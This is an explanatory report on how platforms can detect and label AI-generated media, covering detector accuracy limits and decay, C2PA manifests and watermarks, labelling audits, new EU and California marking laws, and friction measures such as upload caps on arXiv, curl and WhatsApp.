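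Partial fakes are a particular problem for image and video detectors. When a video mixed real and altered faces, Chandra and colleagues' open-source detectors were 31% less accurate than on other videos, and still 17% less accurate after further training. When the alteration was not to a face, the gap grew from 17% to 35% after further training. These detectors look for altered faces, so more training examples may not be enough. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark by the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

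### A limit on every detector

Some researchers have argued that detection must eventually fail because generators are learning to imitate human work. Sadasivan and colleagues made this argument precise using total variation distance (TV). For any set of texts, a model's text and a person's text each have some chance of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all such sets. It is 0 if the model and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

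Any detector with a fixed threshold picks out one such set, namely the texts that it flags. The chance that AI text falls in the set is t, the chance that human text does is f, and the difference can't exceed TV. So for any detector,

t ≤ f + TV

and it follows that

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. To catch 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. The label in the earlier example requires t to be about 50% when f is 1%, so it needs a TV of at least 0.49. More training data can bring a detector closer to the limit set by TV but can't raise that limit.

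Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to one sample of text and rises as the detector sees more. Their example is an account on Twitter with many posts. If all the posts come from the same source and are independent of one another, the TV between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts, n, grows. To reach a given AUC, even the best possible detector needs

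n of at least the order of (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − AUC))

where δ is the TV for a single post. The number of posts needed thus quadruples whenever δ halves. If the constant that the theorem leaves open were 1, an AUC of 0.99 would take about 115 posts at a δ of 0.2 and about 460 at a δ of 0.1.

Longer texts help in the same way, and the review *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends joining short posts by one author before testing them. This fails when a person writes some posts and generates others, because the posts don't share a source.

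Schnell points out that the two results are compatible, since one is about the distance between the sources and the other is about how much evidence the detector gets. In practice, both sources keep changing, as new models write differently and people who use AI tools may change how they write.

The limit does not yet constrain detection of long English prose. By the same inequality, t − f on a test estimates the lowest value TV can have for the material tested. Pangram's near-perfect results on Desai and colleagues' documents put TV for that material at about 0.97 or more. Epoch AI's results put it at around 0.9 or more for the imitations of known authors. For video, the poor benchmark results show only that current detectors fail, not that TV is low, because a better detector might find differences that these miss.

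The theory also explains why processing files can make detection harder. Any processing that treats real and synthetic files alike can shrink the total variation distance between them or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. Once compression has destroyed a trace, no later detector can recover it from that copy.

### How long a label keeps paying

None of these studies follows one detector over time, so none gives a rate of decay. A platform has to get its own rate from the monthly tests. As an example, take the classifier that starts with t = 80% and f = 1%, and suppose that t halves every six months. After m months,

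t = 80% × 2^(−m/6)

Labeling prevents more harm than it causes while t, the share of targets the classifier catches, is above t_min. For this classifier, t_min was about 50%, and t falls to that level when 2^(m/6) = 1.6, which gives m = 6 × log₂(1.6), or about four months. After that, the wrong labels do more harm than the correct ones prevent, even though the classifier still catches about half the targets.

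The platform could instead start with a higher threshold, where t = 50% and f = 0.1%. The label then needs a t of only 5%, which the classifier would take about 20 months to reach at the same rate of decay. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the crisis videos show that detection at strict thresholds can collapse completely. Still, t can fall much further before it becomes too low for the label when the false-positive rate is low, so a platform that expects its detector to degrade quickly should favor a low rate.

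A rise in f can end the label's usefulness sooner than a fall in t. Even if t stays at 80%, the label stops being useful once f exceeds 1.6%. That could happen if a popular new phone processes photographs in a way that makes the classifier flag them as AI-generated, so the platform needs to test the classifier on new photographs of known origin as well as on its archive.

Over the first four months, the label's total gain is about 860,000B, where B is the harm that one correct label averts. If retraining brings t back to 80%, the next four months produce the same gain, so retraining is worthwhile if it costs less than 860,000B. That limit is $86,000 if a correct label is worth ten cents and $8,600 if it is worth one cent. The cost should include computing time, collecting and labelling new fakes, and repeating the false-positive tests.

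The table shows what the label gains on average if the platform retrains at different intervals, before it pays for the retraining.

| Retrain every | t just before retraining | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 387,000B |
| 2 months | 63% | 325,000B |
| 3 months | 57% | 268,000B |
| 4 months | 50% | 215,000B |

Moving from quarterly to monthly retraining adds about 119,000B a month but requires eight more retrainings a year, so it is worthwhile only if each retraining costs less than about 179,000B.

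This assumes that retraining works, and the evidence is mixed. When Chandra and colleagues trained open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest, AUC rose by an average of 58% for video and 81% for audio, but only 5% for images. One audio detector's AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The retrained video and audio detectors came close to the best commercial tools, which suggests that the vendors' advantage comes mostly from their training data.

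The poor result for images may partly reflect how the team trained the models. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the same image methods more carefully and reached 81% accuracy on the collection, compared with 63% in the original study and 82% for the best commercial tool. A platform should therefore have a second team try, or test a vendor's model, before it decides that retraining has failed.

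If careful retraining restores t only to 60%, the label is worthwhile for less than seven weeks and gains about 120,000B, a seventh of what full recovery would bring. At ten cents a label, that is $12,000, which is unlikely to cover the cost of collecting and labelling the new fakes.

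## Replacing detection with provenance and watermarks

Manifests and watermarks don't go out of date the way classifiers do, because a new generator can add the same mark as the old one. But they work only if the company behind the generator adds the mark and everyone who handles the file leaves it intact.

### Signing and checking a file

Suppose someone asks a commercial image generator for a picture of a tornado. Before the picture leaves the company's servers, software attaches a C2PA manifest (C2PA, 2025). Every manifest needs at least two assertions, which are statements about the picture. One lists the actions behind the file, such as "created" or "edited", and another holds a hash of the picture's data. The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds. It also attaches a certificate in which an outside authority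 vouches that the key belongs to the company. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website. An outside service can add a time stamp so that the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires.

When a user edits the picture in software that follows the standard, the software writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". If the record is complete, a platform can therefore tell a camera photograph with one object erased from a picture generated entirely by a model.

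A platform's software can confirm the signer, compare the hashes, and check the time stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. A forger who altered the picture and replaced the hash to match would need the private key to sign the claim again. A successful check therefore shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer's statements are true.

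### Writing and reading a watermark

For the image version of SynthID, Google trained two neural networks together. One makes changes across the whole image that are too faint for people to notice, and the other estimates whether an image contains those changes. During training, engineers distorted the marked images before the second network received them, so the networks learned a watermark that survives common alterations.

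Google keeps its watermarking networks private. Someone with unlimited use of the watermark reader could keep altering a picture until the mark disappeared, or keep altering a genuine photograph until the reader detected a mark. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), encourages companies to limit how often anyone can query a reader.

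A text watermark works through the choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division at each position, and the model chooses more often from one half when several words would fit. Anyone with the key can count how many words fall in the favored half. In a human-written passage of n words, about n/2 do, with a standard deviation of √n/2.

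If the model picks favored words 65% of the time, a 200-word passage will contain about 130 of them, where chance would give 100. A human writer would match that less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-word passage will contain about 13, where chance would give 10, and about one human passage in eight has at least that many. SynthID's text version uses a more elaborate rule for choosing words, but short passages are hard for the same reason. The Code exempts very short text from watermarking and lets companies restrict access to their text watermark readers to verified experts.

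Text watermarks have an advantage over classifiers because their false-positive rate follows from the key and doesn't jump when the text is in an unfamiliar dialect. Image watermark detectors still need testing on genuine pictures, but those pictures wouldn't normally contain an artificial pattern.

### What handling does to each mark

Most platforms compress pictures on upload. The compressed copy looks the same, but its data are different, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches. Many platforms also discard the manifest. A platform can avoid both problems by checking the manifest before compression and signing a new one for its own copy. This doesn't help with screenshots, which are new files that never had a manifest.

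A watermark usually survives both, but not every change to an image. EBU (2026), the union of European public broadcasters, found that SynthID's reader did not detect the watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google-generated image. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's reader failed to identify some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that its watermark can withstand common edits but that a heavy crop may remove it.

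| Handling | Signed manifest | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Platform compresses the file | Hash stops matching; many platforms discard the record | Usually survives, but heavy compression can destroy it |
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Crop | Hash stops matching unless the editor signs a new manifest | Survives some crops |
| Photo of a screen | Lost | May be lost |
| Heavy filters or edits | Hash stops matching unless the editor signs a new manifest | May be lost |

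A watermark that holds a reference number also lets a platform recover the stored manifest from a screenshot. When the watermark is gone too, the platform can search by fingerprint, a short description of the picture that stays similar after small changes. But a fingerprint finds near matches, and a genuine photograph is a near match for its AI-edited version. C2PA recommends that a person review such results, so a platform shouldn't label automatically on a fingerprint alone.

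### The coverage formula

The share of targets that marks catch is the product of three shares:

recall = g × s × d

Here g is the share of targets that come from generators that mark their output, s is the share of those marks that survive until upload, and d is the share of surviving marks that the platform reads and shows. If 70% of targets come from generators that mark their output, 60% of the marks survive, and the platform reads and shows 80% of the surviving marks, recall is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%.

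In the example with 50,000 targets among ten million daily uploads, marks would catch 16,800 targets. If they caused no wrong flags, labelling based on marks would be worth 16,800B a day. That is slightly more than the 15,125B from the classifier that caught 80% of targets and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, but less than the roughly 22,500B from the same classifier at its higher threshold.

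Recall can't be higher than its smallest factor. If the platform read and showed every surviving mark, recall would rise only to 42%, and the platform can't raise it above 70% while g stays at 0.7.

### What the audits found

Indicator, the publication that ran the labelling audits, has tested the last two factors twice. In its October 2025 audit, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

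For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. Every platform except Instagram improved. The last column of the table shows each result multiplied by 0.7, which estimates recall if 70% of targets came from generators that mark their output.

| Platform | Test posts labelled, March 2026 | Estimated recall |
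|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 47% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 47% |
| YouTube | About 50% | About 35% |
| TikTok | About a third | About 23% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 10% |

The assumed values of 0.6 and 0.8 multiply to 48%, so the 34% in the worked example roughly describes YouTube.

These figures are best cases. All three companies had promised to mark their output, so g was close to 1 in the audit, but people making the media that platforms need to catch can choose any tool. Indicator also wasn't trying to hide where its files came from, but a scammer would be. Pinterest runs classifiers on images without an obvious marker, so some of its labels may not have come from marks.

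One result may be too pessimistic for some purposes. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. Such a platform could still demote or count marked posts.

Much of the failure in March came from mismatched formats. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, explains that OpenAI and Google recorded AI origin in a C2PA manifest, while Meta put it in the ordinary photo metadata that news agencies have long used. LinkedIn recognized everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognized Meta's tag and OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which followed a different version of the standard. Each platform therefore missed one of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of record. Either platform might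 have scored close to 100% on this test if its software had read both kinds in all current versions.

Low coverage in an audit does not always justify keeping a classifier, because the marks may be arriving without the platform reading them. In that case, fixing the reading software could add more correct labels than retraining a detector, with far fewer mistakes.

### Finding the right reader

Manifests follow a public standard that anyone can implement, but each watermark needs its own reader. The EBU reports that SynthID's reader covers Google's tools. OpenAI has adopted the SynthID watermark, but its public checker handles only images and audio. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's checker covers tools from its parent company, ByteDance.

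In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for the public detection tools that new laws in California and the EU had begun to require. They examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Suno and ElevenLabs, and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies did not appear to offer a dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector recognized every image from its own company's generator.

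A company's failure to recognize its own images is a bad sign for platforms, which have to recognize everyone's. A platform that ran ten readers on ten million daily uploads would make 100 million checks a day. If each reader wrongly found a mark in one genuine file in 100,000, the ten together would produce about 1,000 wrong flags a day, still about a hundredth of the number from the classifier in the example.

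A shared system should reduce this work. According to IPTC (2026), companies that signed the Code have until February 2, 2027 to offer a common way to route a query to the correct reader. One option is a public "signpost" in the file that identifies the reader.

### Accurate marks and wrong labels

Even if a platform reads every mark correctly, its labels can have poor precision, because a mark shows that someone used an AI tool, not that the post is a target. Suppose 1% of the 9,950,000 other uploads are ordinary photographs that people retouched with an AI eraser, which correctly marked them. A platform that labels every marked file would correctly label 16,800 targets and wrongly label 99,500 photographs. Its precision would be 14%, below the 20% that a label needs, and labelling would lose 8,075B a day.

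The remedy is to check what a mark records as well as whether one is present. Suppose the platform ignores marks that record only minor edits, which removes 95% of the wrong labels but also a tenth of the correct ones. Labelling then gains about 13,900B a day. The platform can't ignore every edit, because a face swap is also an edit to a real video. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage generators to record the type of operation, such as object removal, but signing the Code doesn't oblige a company to do so.

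Signatures and watermarks can both be forged. An attacker could steal a signing key or trick a certificate authority into issuing a certificate. C2PA publishes a list of trusted signers and has each certificate record how well the signing product protects its keys, so a platform can trust some signatures less than others. An attacker might also copy a watermark from AI pictures onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. Companies that sign the Code have to test their marks against copying as well as removal. When a file carries both a valid camera signature and a generator's watermark, a platform should send it to a reviewer instead of relying on either mark alone.

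Removal is much easier, and EBU notes that internet users have already built tools that they say remove SynthID watermarks. As with classifiers, recall overstates the protection when the most harmful uploaders evade detection. Suppose the 50,000 daily targets consist of 40,000 careless posts and 10,000 deceptive ones, and that marks catch 40% of the careless posts but 8% of the deceptive ones. Overall recall is still 34%, but if a deceptive post does ten times as much harm as a careless one, the posts that marks catch account for only 17% of the harm.

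### When no mark turns up

At a recall of 34%, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a file is genuine. Imagine a suspicious tornado clip that a moderator thinks has an even chance of being synthetic. If 34% of synthetic clips carry a readable mark and no genuine ones do, the chance that an unmarked clip is synthetic is

(0.5 × 0.66) / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5) ≈ 40%

Finding no mark lowers the estimated probability that an item is synthetic only from 50% to 40%. If recall were 95%, the estimate would fall to about 5%, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the whole system works.

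For this reason, a platform should report "no mark found" and never "authentic". The wording matters because viewers may already give unlabelled pictures a little extra trust, as the experiments on implied authenticity suggested.

Signed records from cameras are better evidence that an item is genuine. A platform can also make its classifier more accurate by exempting signed photographs from it. If 30% of genuine uploads carried a valid camera signature, the 99,500 wrong flags in the example would fall to about 70,000. People would try to exploit the exemption by photographing AI pictures with a signing camera, so a platform might withhold it from accounts with no history.

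### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, explains that this duty began on August 2, 2026 for systems new to the market. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until December 2, so the duty now covers both groups. Companies needn't mark anything their systems generated before August 2. Since that date, organizations that use AI to make deepfakes have also had to label them visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

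Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, under which most media should carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. The Code describes forensic detection, its term for classifiers that need no mark, as not yet mature enough to satisfy the law. By November 18, 2026, 103 organizations had signed the part on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs (European Commission, 2026). Midjourney, xAI and ByteDance are not on the list, so they have to show compliance with the law in some other way.

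Article 50 doesn't require a platform that only hosts other people's posts to look for marks. The Code encourages but doesn't require signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. EU law therefore mainly affects g, the share of targets that come from generators that mark their output, and s, because it requires marks to be robust.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and the state rewrote much of it on September 30. The new text (CalMatters, 2026) covers any publicly accessible system that generates images, audio or video, while the old version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Each file needs a hidden mark that names the system, shows whether the system created or altered the content, and is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technology allows. Cropping, sharpening, color changes and similar edits need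 no mark, which should reduce wrong labels on retouched photographs. Companies must also provide a free tool for checking their marks.

Starting January 1, 2027, the companion bill (CalMatters, 2026) will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data, show users when it identifies content as AI-generated or camera-made, and stop knowingly removing it. The duty covers only data that comply or interoperate with widely adopted standards, so it probably excludes a watermark that only one company can read. Amendments to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) add rules for two other groups.

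| From | Where | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Providers of new generative systems | Add machine-readable marks |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Organizations that publish deepfakes | Add visible labels |
| August 2, 2026; all sizes since September 30 | California | Image, audio and video generators | Add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | Providers of systems on sale before August 2 | Add machine-readable marks |
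| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms | Detect and show standard provenance data; don't knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Sites that offer AI models for download | Don't knowingly offer generators that add no marks |
| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Add hidden marks by default |

California's platform rule directly affects d. If the rule and better watermarks together raised s × d from 48% to 80%, recall in the example would rise from 34% to 56% with no change in who marks their output. But the penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so one continuing breach would bring about $1.8 million a year in penalties, which a large platform could treat as a running cost.

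### Generators that won't cooperate

Laws on marking have the least effect on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Signing requires a secret key, and a program that signs on the user's computer would have to contain that key, so the user could extract it. The Code therefore waives its rule on protecting keys where local installation makes protection impossible.

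Watermarks have a similar weakness, since a user can delete the step that adds them if it runs separately after the model produces a picture. The Code encourages developers to train the model to produce pictures that are already marked. This mark is harder to remove, but a user can train the model further until it fades. For open-source systems, the Code requires only a note in the documentation, not a license that forbids removing metadata. WITNESS (2026) listed requirements for open-weight models among four areas where a draft of the Code needed strengthening.

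California's rule for download sites could reduce the supply of models that add no marks, but it can't remove copies that people already have. The Digital Omnibus bans "nudifier" apps in the EU from December 2026, but an operator who ignores the ban is also unlikely to add a watermark that identifies the product.

### When marks can take over

The platform can measure recall without estimating the three factors. To track the classifier, it already needs a monthly random sample of uploads in which reviewers find about 200 targets. Running every available reader on those targets gives the share that carry a usable mark, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points if the share is 34%. Test files like Indicator's then help show why the other targets are missed. If the platform labels 48% of its test files but only 34% of real targets, about 70% of targets come from generators that mark their output,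 assuming that real marks survive as well as the test ones.

Platforms should replace a classifier with provenance marks and watermarks when the classifier would find too few of the targets that marks miss to justify its wrong flags, either because few exist or because they are hard to detect. If marks catch 34% of targets, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of other uploads must find 75% of the remaining targets for its labels to break even, while one that wrongly flags 0.1% must find only 7.5%. A platform might therefore drop automatic labelling at the lower threshold, which gives the 1% error rate, and keep it at the higher one.

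The answer also differs by medium. For video, the case for marks is strong because classifiers are weak. The traditional detectors that Liang and colleagues tested caught at most 7.5% of crisis fakes on average while flagging 5% of genuine clips. Instagram's estimated recall of 10% would be better, provided the platform ignores marks from minor edits. Platforms that police long AI text in English should keep their classifiers, because the best ones catch nearly all AI passages with almost no errors. Marks are a weaker defense there because plain text can't carry metadata, a person can paraphrase a watermark away, and California's marking rule doesn't cover text.

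Marks are also a poor substitute for classifiers in measuring trends. If a platform gets better at reading marks, it will find more marked posts even if people post no more AI content. To interpret the count, the platform needs an independent estimate of how much AI content people post, which a classifier with known error rates can supply.

The choice is hardest for fraud and sexual deepfakes. Their makers can pick a tool that adds no marks, so g may be close to zero however many companies sign the Code. That is a reason not to rely on provenance for those harms, but it doesn't improve a weak classifier. A platform with neither useful marks nor a reliable classifier has to look for evidence outside the file.

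## Adding friction and removing rewards

A platform can also make bulk posting slower, more expensive or less profitable, which requires no evidence about how a file was made. A mass poster keeps going as long as each item earns more than it costs to make and post, and AI has cut the cost of making one to almost nothing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the effect on arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals publish them. A practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers once meant that volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI has lifted that limit, and open repositories now receive many more submissions per author. Friction restores some of the lost expense and effort, mainly for the people who post most.

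### A daily cap in numbers

Suppose that on the platform with ten million daily uploads and 50,000 targets, 100 mass posters upload 400 targets each, or 40,000 in total, and 10,000 other people upload one each. Suppose too that 1,000 ordinary users, such as wedding photographers, each want to upload 20 items that day, and that nobody else wants to upload more than ten.

A cap of ten uploads a day cuts the mass posters' uploads from 40,000 to 1,000. It also blocks 10,000 genuine uploads, half of what the photographers wanted to post. The cap stops 78% of all targets and 0.1% of everything else, and 80% of the uploads it blocks are targets. The classifier with the higher threshold caught 50% of targets at the same false-positive rate. Wrongly blocking an upload does little harm, because the photographer can post the rest the next day.

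These figures are invented, but a platform can get real figures from its own logs by counting how many established users would exceed each possible cap.

The cap also makes the classifier less useful. With 11,000 targets left, a classifier that catches 80% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other items makes 8,800 correct flags and about 99,400 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 29% to 8%, and labelling goes from a net gain of 15,125B a day to a net loss of about 16,000B. But most of the remaining targets come from people posting a single fake, and those fakes may be the most harmful. If a correct label on one of them averts about three times as much harm as the average correct label did before the cap, the classifier is still worth running.

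### Books and preprints

According to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*, Amazon lowered its cap on new self-published books to three a day in September 2023 and expected the change to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception. Three a day is more than 1,000 books a year, so the rule barely affects anyone who writes their own. Its effect is hard to measure. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in new titles, and Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* reports that the company wouldn't disclose the earlier, looser limit. The Alliance of Independent Authors noted that Amazon hadn't published the new limit either, which makes later changes hard to spot from outside.

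arXiv first tried a narrower rule. Its notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced in October of that year that computer science review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before their authors can submit them. The Decoder reports that authors have to supply proof of acceptance. Moderators no longer have to guess whether AI wrote a survey, but the work of judging it moves to reviewers elsewhere.

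A year later, arXiv capped submissions for everyone. Since October 1, 2026, each person has been limited to two submissions a month and three active at once. Rejected submissions count toward the cap because bad papers also take up moderators' time, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice the 20,569 of two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

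Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000, about 4% above September's. Submissions had been growing by roughly 3% a month over the previous two years, so the cap had no visible effect in its first month. One month is a short test, and nobody knows how many papers October would have brought without the cap. But the rule has an obvious gap, because it binds only the person who submits a paper. Telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

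### Ending payment for bug reports

Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and by January 2026 it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of reports in earlier years were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in plausible but false reports written by AI. The project stopped paying on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

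Reports dropped sharply in February, but that month is poor evidence because curl had also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, and some people may not have found the new address. Curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the nonsense had stopped, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of them confirmed. For every 100 reports in 2025, of which fewer than five were real, there were now about 200, of which about 31 were real.

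The end of payment probably doesn't explain why the quality of curl's reports improved. Asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Payment doesn't fully explain the original flood either, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no meaningful rise. Curl's case shows that the volume of reports can reach new highs even when no reward is offered.

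Curl's experience also shows that a detector would have helped little. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by October he had received hundreds of reports over a few months, all of which involved AI to some extent. A perfect AI detector would have flagged them all. A rule rejecting flagged reports would probably have rejected the one that led curl to bring forward its October release to fix its first high-severity flaw since 2023.

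Curl therefore kept adding other kinds of friction. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) says the month went fine and the maintainers recovered, but one stretch in October brought about ten reports a day. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor flaws publicly so that more volunteers can share the work. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* classes over 90% of recent submissions as minor. Curl also now limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg's weekly report, October 24). This is gentler than a monthly limit because contributors can send more once their good work is accepted.

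Curl has so far refused to charge for reports. Stenberg argues that international payments bring refunds and disputes, and that a fee would put off some people who have found real flaws.

### Paying less for mass-produced videos

In July 2025, YouTube also reworded its rule on which channels can earn advertising money, renaming "repetitious content" as "inauthentic content" and specifying that mass-produced videos don't qualify. It presented the change as a clarification of an old rule, so a before-and-after comparison wouldn't cleanly measure its effect. In August 2026, *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content* (Michelle, 2026) still listed YouTube among platforms tightening their scrutiny.

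Like other spam rules, this one applies to repetitive content, regardless of how it was made. A creator penalized by mistake loses income, but the videos stay up. The rule has no effect on people whose reward comes from elsewhere, such as scammers who get money from their victims.

### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, which rules out running a classifier on its servers. It limits forwarding instead. In January 2019 it cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five worldwide, a limit it had already introduced in India. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards. Weeks later it reported a 70% drop in such messages. That figure is WhatsApp's own and includes both true and false messages.

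A small change in the forwarding limit can determine whether a message keeps spreading. Suppose each chat has 20 other members and 2% of the people who see a message forward it. If each forwarder sends it to five chats, 100 people see it and two of them forward it again, so it keeps spreading. If each forwarder sends it to one chat, 20 people see it and on average 0.4 of them forward it, so it dies out. But if the message is so gripping that 6% of people forward it, each forwarder leads to an average of 1.2 new ones even under the one-chat limit, so it still spreads, though more slowly than with five chats.

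In a 2019 simulation based on data from public WhatsApp groups, Philipe Melo and colleagues similarly found that the five-chat limit delayed messages considerably but could not stop highly viral ones. The delay is still useful if fact-checkers or the police use the time, but the limit also delays true messages, such as flood warnings.

### Why a platform might stop enforcing disclosure

Caps and payment rules ignore how an item was made. Many platforms also ask creators to say when they used AI, and punish those they catch hiding it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model that choice. Each creator makes one item and either does the work by hand, uses AI and says so, or uses AI and hides it. Their payoffs are

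by hand: (1 − m) − c

AI, disclosed: (1 − m)·a·q − d

AI, hidden: (1 − m)·[(1 − β)·q + β·(a·h·q − F)] − d

Here m is the platform's cut, c the cost of working by hand and d the lower cost of working with AI. A handmade item is worth 1 to viewers, and an AI item is worth q to viewers who don't know how it was made. For viewers who do know, the AI item keeps a share a of that value, which varies from 0 to 1 between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. The detector is right with probability β. Creators caught hiding their use of AI lose a further part of the value, keeping a share h of it, and pay a penalty F.

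Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with m = 30%, c = 0.5, β = 60% and h = 0.8. The table applies their formulas to those values, assuming that AI halves production costs. Penalties are in units of what a handmade item earns.

| Value of an AI item (q) | Penalty that would end all hiding | Platform's best penalty | By hand | AI, hidden | AI, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
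| 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI items are about as good as handmade ones, a small penalty is enough to stop creators from hiding their use of AI, and the platform imposes that penalty. As AI items improve, hiding becomes more tempting and full deterrence needs a larger penalty, but the platform stops raising the penalty.

The platform takes a share of what each item earns, so it gains when hiding AI use raises a creator's earnings. At q = 1.6, a creator whose audience discounts disclosed AI work by half earns 0.80 before costs by disclosing and 1.02 on average by hiding it, so the platform benefits from the concealment. A creator whose audience discounts it by 90% would bring in 0.72 by hiding it and 1 by working by hand. A moderate penalty discourages the second creator from hiding AI use without stopping the first. At q = 2, hidden AI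 work is worth almost as much as handmade work even with the most hostile audiences. Any penalty would mostly push other creators into disclosures that lower their earnings, so the best penalty is zero.

Better detection can lower profit for the same reason. With the same values, if a platform has no disclosure rule and only labels what its detector finds, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% increases its income by 3% when q = 1, because creators with hostile audiences go back to working by hand. When q = 2, it reduces income by 9%, because the detector mostly labels items that viewers would have valued fully without the label. Under a disclosure rule, Wu and colleagues find that better detection never raises profit, and lowers it once AI items are good enough.

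None of this makes weak enforcement good for the public. The model counts a fooled viewer's attention as income but omits the harm to the viewer, so it leaves out B, the harm a correct flag averts. It also leaves out C, because it assumes that a free appeal always clears wrongly flagged human work. Wu and colleagues also find that a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit, even where it raises the platform's. The model is most useful as a warning about motives. A platform may want to drop a detector because it works, just when viewers find AI content hardest to recognize. A fall in revenue from labelled videos is not evidence that the labels do more harm than good.

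### What friction can't do

In the upload example, the 10,000 people who post one fake each never reach the cap. Someone who fakes a candidate's confession or a sexual video of a classmate isn't after advertising income. Forwarding limits may slow the spread of such a video, but stopping it takes a complaint, a reviewer or a detector with a very low false-positive rate.

Friction also burdens some honest people more than others. Ten co-authors who take turns submitting can send arXiv 20 papers a month, while a researcher working alone can send two. When arXiv restricted review and position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to post theirs there instead, an option that researchers without a university don't have. Waiting periods for new accounts are, by design, hardest on newcomers.

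Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that, under arXiv's cap, moderators' time limits how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much good science people are doing. This is a strong objection to a permanent cap, since researchers with AI tools may produce more than two good papers a month. It is a weaker argument for having no limit, because the volunteer moderators' hours are limited either way and a backlog would delay everyone. Exceptions for people with a good record, like those Amazon offers, would partly address the objection.

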